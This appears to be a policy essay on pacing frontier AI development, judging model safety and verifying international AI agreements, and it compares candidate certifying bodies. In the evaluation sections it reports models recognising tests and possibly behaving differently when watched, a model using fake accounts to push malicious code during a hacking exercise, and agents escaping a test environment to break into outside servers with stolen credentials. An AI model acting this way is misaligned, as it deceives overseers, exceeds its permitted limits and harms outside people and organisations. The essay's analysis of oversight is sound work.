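A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September calls for AI companies to work together, under an arrangement that third parties can verify, until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race to build more capable systems. But safety and capability have no common unit, so a company could claim that this condition had been met by choosing measures that made its safety work look faster.

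Another approach is to require a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had answered their objections. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might continue much as before with "a stamp of approval".

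Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid that judgement by limiting something auditors can measure. Companies would regularly report how they used their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and only a limited share could go to making models more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year. They don't think a year is likely to be enough, and want governments to use it to set up a more lasting system. A cap is easier to enforce than a safety case, but it doesn't by itself provide a way to decide when to remove it.

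In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the abilities to make AI safe and to judge how risky it is. A treaty or a cap provides restraint, but deciding when to lift it requires judging the risk well, and most of these proposals do not provide a way to do that.

For now, companies that want to train AI models make some of these judgements themselves. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

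### Would AI development ever restart?

Critics of a pause worry that it would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the forum writer wolajacy argues that rapid progress depends on the momentum of investment. A pause would scare investors away, and humanity might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than even a moderate existential risk. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks development is very unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares the worry to a burning man refusing to let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again.

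The history of AI funding supports Grace on the narrower point. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and investors came back both times. A legal ban could last longer than a slump, especially if ending it required a consensus, but it would have to survive constant pressure from companies and governments that would gain a great deal from lifting it.

The two sides also disagree about how much a delay would cost. The stopping rule for epidemics shows why this matters. It is worth waiting another year only if

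(chance that the system is dangerous) × (chance that the year reveals it) × (loss from a catastrophe) > (cost of a year's delay)

Suppose a year of research has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a fatal flaw if one exists. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay should stop waiting once the risk falls to 0.2 per cent, but if it would be a million times as bad, they should wait until the risk is two in a million. Ord counts humanity's whole future as part of the loss, so he has reason to set the limit very low. Amodei emphasises the harm delay does to people alive now, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

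The rule also supports asking what anyone would do with the extra time, as Amodei did about the 2023 pause. If another year would teach researchers nothing, there is no point in waiting for evidence, though the system may still be too dangerous to build at all.

Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and Lifland thinks reaching that point would take many years of slower development. None of them gives a figure for "very small", which a certifier would need. Without an agreed figure, one government could see a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe as success while another saw it as a reason to keep the ban.

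## What evidence could a verdict on AI security rest on?

Even if governments agreed on an acceptable level of risk from AI, somebody would still have to show that the real risk was below it. How hard that is depends on what the certifier wants to claim. There are at least four possible claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

- This model is safe to release.
- This developer's risk is low, counting the models it uses only inside the company.
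- No one is secretly building a dangerous system.
- The dangerous period has passed.

An official with evidence for one of these claims could easily sound as if he had proved another, as John Kerry did when he left out the word "declared".

### Is this model safe to release?

Evaluators usually begin with capability tests, which measure whether a model could do serious harm. Failing a task is less conclusive than completing it, because the model might succeed with better instructions or more attempts. The most reassuring result is a clear failure at something easier than the dangerous task.

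Such failures are getting harder to find. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not set one without harder tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

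In September METR assessed the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, and based its main conclusion on one task about training a small language model, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text. As models become too capable for the tests to measure, evaluators depend more on what the developer tells them.

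Auditors test a model's alignment by putting it in simulated situations where it could deceive users or exceed its instructions, and studying what it does. These tests work only if the model behaves the same way outside them, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Anthropic measures how often a model thinks it is being tested, partly by examining the model's internal activity, which can reveal awareness that the model never puts into words. In 43 per cent of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, these readings suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. The forum writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour,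 or in which direction.

How much test awareness weakens an audit depends on which tests the model recognises, and an average recognition rate doesn't show that. Suppose a model would show a harmful tendency in 10 per cent of the conversations it took to be real, but hides it whenever it recognises a test. If it recognised a random 43 per cent of tests, 100 test conversations would still have a 99.7 per cent chance of exposing the tendency. But if it recognised every test that offered a chance to do serious harm, no number of conversations would expose it.

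The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had noticed the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models had noticed, their good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

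Incident records are a different kind of evidence because they show harm that a model has actually caused. METR (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded the user's limits and by how deceptive it was. But a short list of incidents is reassuring only if somebody has searched thoroughly. In July 2026, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case while collecting material for METR.

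Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found nothing else as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This search was much better, but it relied on one Anthropic model to judge others and was not designed to find misbehaviour that didn't involve the internet.

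In all four cases, the model's instructions falsely described its environment as a simulation with no internet connection. Believing that a situation is a test can therefore also make a model less careful, so this belief does not always make a model look safer than it is.

### Is this developer's risk low?

A company's most dangerous models may be ones it hasn't released. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that misaligned models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers. A verdict on a developer must therefore cover its unreleased models, the tasks staff give them, and the monitoring meant to catch misbehavior. METR tried such an assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

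Anthropic organised its August report much like a safety case, which breaks one large claim into smaller ones so that critics can attack each one separately. For example, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive flaw that nobody had noticed. It thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if the models did have such a flaw.

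It supported "very unlikely" with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training it had actually used, and its alignment tests. None of them supported more than "unlikely" by itself, but modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Someone who began with a 20 per cent suspicion of a hidden flaw, and thought that each argument halved the odds, would end at about 1.5 per cent. If all four arguments had the same weakness, they might be worth little more than one, which would leave the suspicion at about 11 per cent.

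Test awareness could be such a weakness, since a model that behaved well only when it thought it was being tested would make several of these arguments look stronger than they were. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, mainly over this point. In August, Anthropic itself listed among the limitations of its case that test awareness might be more common than it believed.

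Anthropic's confidence has also fallen. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" by August 2026, and had disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automated filter against chemical and biological misuse, which staff had not noticed earlier.

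METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

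The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so Anthropic might have reached the same verdict if the danger had been greater.

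Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The agreement also rests on the models' limited capability, which is a good reason to call today's models safe but becomes a weaker one as models grow more capable.

METR (2026) reached similar conclusions about a separate danger, the automation of research by AI. In May it agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

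By November METR had seen far more. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It estimated that AI was making research at the company about 1.9 times as fast. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites that estimate when he objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. He thinks most such decisions turn out well but calls them "a function of vibes", because the company does not say beforehand what result would change its mind. Smallpox workers, by contrast, knew that one confirmed case would restart the count.

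The public cannot check much of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative before *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, saying that it could help other developers move faster. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company adds that some safety information would be useful to malicious people. Anthropic now gives a METR team access similar to an employee's and lets METR publish its conclusions. The access should make those conclusions more accurate, but outsiders have to take them largely on trust.

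### Is anyone secretly building a dangerous system?

Examining a cooperative company is not enough for a verdict on AI security. If governments adopted the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, inspectors would have to check what the declared data centres were doing and establish that there were no undeclared ones. The second task is much harder, as it is with chemical weapons.

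At a declared site, inspectors could use accounting similar to the uranium balance in South Africa. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how inspectors would estimate how much computing the chips had done from sensor measurements, such as electricity use. They would then rerun samples of the declared work on trusted machines and check whether the declared work accounted for the estimated computing.

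Small errors in the accounts would matter here too. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 3.5 × 10^19 calculations a day, so a run at the treaty's limit takes about 29,000 chip-days. A site with 10,000 such chips provides a million chip-days in 100 days. If the accounts were wrong by 3 per cent, or 30,000 chip-days, the operator could hide an entire forbidden run.

Hidden sites are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts supplies roughly 10,000 H100s, which could reach the treaty's limit in about three days. The 16 chips that the treaty lets anyone keep would need about five years, so that allowance looks reasonable. But a site with 1,000 chips would need only a month,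 and it would be far too small for satellites to find reliably.

Records help narrow the search. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It could match only 15 per cent to particular buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could feasibly hide chips in a data centre on the seabed, but that the site would be very hard to maintain and an ordinary industrial building would be easier.

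New chips are easier to track than old ones because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print their circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

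People may be the best source of evidence on any secret data centres that remain, because researchers, electricians and cooling engineers all have to know something about a large one. If 500 people knew about a secret site and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be over 99 per cent. With 50 people it would be about 39 per cent, and a government could reduce it much further by choosing them for their loyalty or threatening their families. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because states would probably sign such a treaty only when many people were already worried about AI. Their argument is more convincing for open societies than for closed ones.

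Studies from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree about which methods are ready:

| Method | What it could show | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Violations at declared or hidden sites | Usable with little preparation; reliability unknown |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use; may miss small sites |
| Chip sales and ownership records | Who holds the chips | Partly in use; many gaps |
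| Switching off a declared site under inspection | That its chips are idle | Needs access, but little new technology |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether actual work matches declared work | Needs research and trials |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Needs research; some existing chips may need replacing |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines 20 hardware-based mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and proof of what a training run involved, are still in research and development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that whistleblowers and interviews will be critical if governments need verification soon. Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the longer term, because they could outline a plausible answer to every technical problem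 they identified. They also warn that inspections could leak trade secrets and concentrate power, which gives governments reasons to refuse them.

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a limit on chips that is safe this year may be too high in a few years. Governments could lower it, but they would then have to find smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this is the part of verification that fails first. The alternative is to restrict the research itself, but a new algorithm would be even easier to hide than a small data centre because it needs no warehouse. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

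### Has the dangerous period passed?

Even perfect verification would show only that everyone was following the rules. Baker and colleagues stress that somebody must separately establish whether the rules deal with the danger. A verdict that the dangerous period is over would require evidence that, for years ahead, everyone will follow the rules and the rules will be adequate.

A verdict on smallpox was far easier to reach, because outside laboratories the virus could survive only in people, who fell visibly ill. A trained AI model is a file that fits on a few hard drives. Someone can copy it in hours and, unlike a laboratory sample of smallpox, send it over the internet. Watching an owner delete one copy does not show whether others exist. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a stolen or hidden copy would be much harder to detect than the project that produced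 it.

The smallpox virus changed little between 1977 and 1979, so the WHO could wait two years and treat the absence of new cases as evidence that the disease was gone. But evidence about AI goes out of date within months. METR's October review covered models from July. Less than three weeks after the review appeared, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which METR considered a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

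The virus also did not respond to the people searching for it. A model that behaves differently under observation is more like Saddam Hussein's government than a disease, but the comparison is limited because a model can recognise a test without planning to deceive the testers, and the 43 per cent figure is a share of audit conversations, not of dangerous ones.

Some features of AI make a certifier's work easier. For now, training a leading model takes thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and a large staff, often for months. Activity on that scale leaves traces that the smallpox cases health workers overlooked in Malawi did not. Certifiers could also monitor the handful of factories that every advanced chip passes through, whereas smallpox had no suppliers to monitor.

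Testers can also run identical copies of a model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail to see what difference it makes, which no inspector could do with a country. If a million independent tests produced no serious failure, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about three in a million. Even that rate may not be low enough, since a model used a billion times could still fail about 3,000 times. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

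Examining models internally could help with that last assumption. Researchers can already detect some signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, whereas Iraqi officials could hide what they were thinking. If researchers learned to measure how much that awareness changes behaviour, they could correct for it or show that it made little difference. Their methods would have to keep working on more capable models, which nobody could confirm until those models existed.

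A certifier with good access might be able to say that the models it examined this year were safe to use and that it had found no large forbidden training run. It would have to repeat the work regularly, as the IAEA does for its broader conclusion. To say that the dangerous period had passed, it would also need reason to think that nobody could later use better algorithms to build a dangerous system with fewer chips than inspectors were looking for.

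## Which bodies could credibly certify AI security?

The WHO Director-General is responsible for declaring a health emergency over, but no law or treaty makes any body responsible for declaring AI secure. Several organisations do parts of that job, and politicians have proposed creating others. As of the end of 2026, the authorities that could stop an AI company have seen much less of the companies' work than the outsiders who see most of it but have no power to stop one.

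### The developers and their auditors

The companies that build advanced models have the models, the training records and the people who understand them, and they can halt a training run the same day. But they pay for their own safety work and lose money when it reveals a serious danger. Their reassurances are therefore weak evidence, though admissions such as Anthropic's raised risk rating are stronger.

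Companies also try to shape the rules that would apply to them. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before the House and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The following month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the government have the power to block such releases, so the draft may not have been the company's final position.

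Outside auditors are supposed to make up for this conflict of interest. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that each will hire one by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety by that date, and to set minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the deadline for the standards, which the companies will write themselves.

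A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to half of the factories in their study, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. In 2013, the team reported that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories went on to pollute less. The White House could ask the six companies to pay into a fund and let somebody else choose the auditors.

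### METR and the dismissals at OpenAI

METR, the non-profit evaluator, comes closer to being independent. It runs on donations and doesn't charge developers for its assessments, although they give it free use of their models. It has also issued the nearest thing to an outside verdict on a developer, agreeing with reservations that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. But METR has no legal right to enter any company or to stop a release, and a company that dislikes its conclusions can stop inviting it.

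METR also needs employees to answer its questions frankly, and a dispute at OpenAI has made it less certain that they will. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

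OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired gave different reasons for the firings, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

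Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

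Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may break a real confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company may enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI is right that it needs some rule, because no company would admit evaluators if its staff could pass on anything they liked. But it hasn't publicly explained what the researchers did wrong, so their former colleagues can't easily tell what they themselves may say to METR.

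This matters to an evaluator even if OpenAI was justified. Suppose 40 employees know about a serious problem and each has a 5 per cent chance of mentioning it. The evaluator then has about an 87 per cent chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each employee's chance to 1 per cent, the evaluator's chance falls to 33 per cent. An evaluator who started at even odds that such a problem existed, and heard nothing, could lower the probability to about 11 per cent without that fear, but only to 40 per cent with it.

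A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company, but it doesn't include private evaluators among those recipients. Legislators could add them. An evaluator could also refuse to begin work until the company had told its staff in writing what they were free to discuss.

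### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money than METR and closer ties to a government. It describes itself as a directorate of the government's science department, so it answers to ministers. Companies let it test their models by agreement, since no British law requires them to. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it may have to judge. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. If it criticises a company too harshly, it could lose the access it needs to make informed criticisms.

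Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI in a 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. ARIA is separate from AISI and doesn't certify anything, but the British government would find it harder to present itself as a neutral judge of AI companies if the people who run its public bodies also worked for those companies.

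The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. The institute's director and research director told him there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also said there was "no reliable evidence" that present techniques could make more capable systems safe.

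An institute that gets more money when ministers are worried has some incentive to alarm them. The latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But anyone who knew of a reliable method could refute the institute by producing it, and METR also found Anthropic's evidence inadequate for ruling out misalignment. The letter's publication is a less encouraging precedent because Burnham requested it, and a future prime minister might not request one that embarrassed the government.

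The American counterpart is in much worse shape. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and belongs to the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

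Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff had recently been instructed to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Some people think this will give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Either could happen, and outsiders can't check findings that the centre doesn't publish.

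A separate American process, created by Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, covers hacking. Security agencies set a classified threshold for a model's cyber capabilities. They can ask developers who take part to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model that crosses it before selected partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors because they don't depend on developers for money. However, they wouldn't be independent of the Department of Defense, which sponsors them and may want the models for itself. The government's process also measures only how well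 a model can hack, not whether people can keep control of it.

### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any existing candidate. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and gets its money from the EU budget. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

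If a developer's documents don't settle whether it has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the source code. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a risk across the EU. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. As of early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a withdrawal under these powers.

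The AI Office would mainly judge whether a developer had followed the law, which is narrower than judging whether its models are safe. Inspectors in Syria were similarly limited to confirming the destruction of declared chemicals. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover the unreleased models that Anthropic considers the likelier source of a catastrophe, especially if the company keeps them in California. The Commission also has to think about trade with the United States and about Europe's own AI industry, which the AI Office is supposed to help. Unlike METR, however, the Commission can legally require a company to cooperate.

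### Scientific panels and the Security Council

Two international groups of scientists report on AI without inspecting anyone. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the more than 100 experts who write it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated advisers. AISI provides staff support for the report. The second full edition came out in February 2026. It summarises published research and describes where scientists disagree, but makes no policy recommendations. The experts have no special access to unreleased models, so they can't check what the companies keep secret.

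The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must produce a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it, and it does not cover military uses of AI. It is widely accepted. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint its members, and only Paraguay and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against.

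The UN Security Council could give a certifying body legal force. If it decides that something threatens international peace, it can bind every member state and create an inspectorate, as it did for Iraq. It has discussed AI since July 2023 but has not decided that AI is such a threat. The Council has no AI expertise of its own and would have to rely on outside experts. Any of its five permanent members could veto action, including the United States and China, where the most capable models come from.

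A veto can also stop the Security Council from ending a measure. In the 1990s, either the United States or Britain could keep sanctions on Iraq in force alone, because lifting them required a new resolution. When the Council lifted sanctions on Iran in 2015, it let any party to the nuclear deal trigger their return, and no permanent member could veto this. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China rejected the result. An agreement on AI could copy this procedure, so that one government's veto couldn't keep an all-clear in place after new evidence of danger appeared.

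### Bodies that exist only as proposals

Members of the US Congress have proposed three versions of a national regulator. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would set up a system under the Commerce Department for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests models | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
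|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Put forward by Representative Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases, limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

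The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He has not sponsored the revised version. Any of these bills that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced to be considered again.

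The SAFE AI Act would create the most capable certifier. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so they would see systems that the EU might not reach. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the Act's measures, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take 18 months to start. The power to limit the growth of capabilities would go to the same small centre that now has $10 million a year and no permanent director. Congress would have to rebuild the centre before anyone could rely on its judgement.

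Others want an international agency modelled on the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders suggested one in May 2023, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Governments have not yet created one. The IAEA itself took about three and a half years to set up after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and the treaty behind most of its inspections came into force only in 1970. The agency's regular budget is now more than €400 million a year.

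The IAEA is also an imperfect model for an AI agency because it mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections voluntarily, and only at sites they offer. An AI agency would have to inspect the strongest countries first. The OPCW is a better model in this respect, because its inspectors worked inside the American and Russian plants that destroyed chemical weapons.

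Burnham's "Manchester Compact" is the newest proposal. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and hopes to use it to agree on four principles: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good purposes. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

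The third principle comes closest to certification, but the Prime Minister's Office does not say who would choose the experts or what would happen if a company refused them. The G20 has no permanent staff and can't make binding law, so the Compact would probably be a political promise, like the declarations that ended the Cold War. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a *Politico* story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of passing its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so AISI can't expect legal powers soon.

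### The candidates compared

The table applies the six criteria for a believable verdict. Most entries on acceptance are guesses, because few of these bodies have yet announced anything for people to accept or reject.

| Candidate | Test set in advance | Access to evidence | Independence | Second checker | Power to reopen and act | Acceptance by those at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own, and they can change it | Full | None | METR, at some companies | Can halt their own work | Low |
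| Auditors under the White House accord | Companies' own standards, due in January | Not yet known | Weak if the company chooses and pays | None planned | None | Unknown |
| METR | Partly | Good where invited | Fairly good, but needs the companies' consent | Few | Can publish, not act | Good among researchers |
| AISI | Standards due soon | Good, by agreement | From companies, fairly good; from ministers, weak | METR tests some of the same models | Can warn, not act | Fairly good in Britain |
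| CAISSI and the NSA | Classified | By request | Weak | None in public | Limited | Doubtful abroad |
| EU AI Office | Yes, in law | Can demand it | Fairly good | Courts and a scientific panel | Strong, within Europe | Good in Europe, contested in the US |
| *International AI Safety Report* | No | Published research | Good | Many reviewers | Can revise, not act | Broad |
| UN scientific panel | No | Published research | Good | Overlaps with the report above | Can revise, not act | Broad, but the US objects |
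| Security Council | No | None of its own | Five states can veto | None | Very strong if they agree | Depends on the vote |
| US regulator (proposed) | Yes, under SAFE | Very good under SAFE | From companies, good; from the president, doubtful | Depends on the bill | Strong, within the US | Doubtful abroad |
| IAEA-style agency (proposed) | Could be | Depends on the treaty | Could be good | Could be national institutes | Depends on the treaty | Broad if the US and China join |
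| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Standards under discussion | By consent | Unknown | Unknown | Probably none | Unknown |

### One certifier, several, or none

Supporters of a single world body can point out that a dangerous AI system would threaten people everywhere, including those in countries with no AI industry. One standard would stop companies from moving to wherever the rules were weakest. A single body would also give everyone a recognised answer, which was valuable when the WHO told governments they could stop vaccinating against smallpox. But its mistakes or corruption would affect the whole world at once, and the United States and China would both have to grant it access.

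Another possibility is to require several rival certifiers to all agree. American and Chinese institutes would each have a strong reason to expose a false assurance by the other side, so their agreement would be more convincing than a verdict from either alone.

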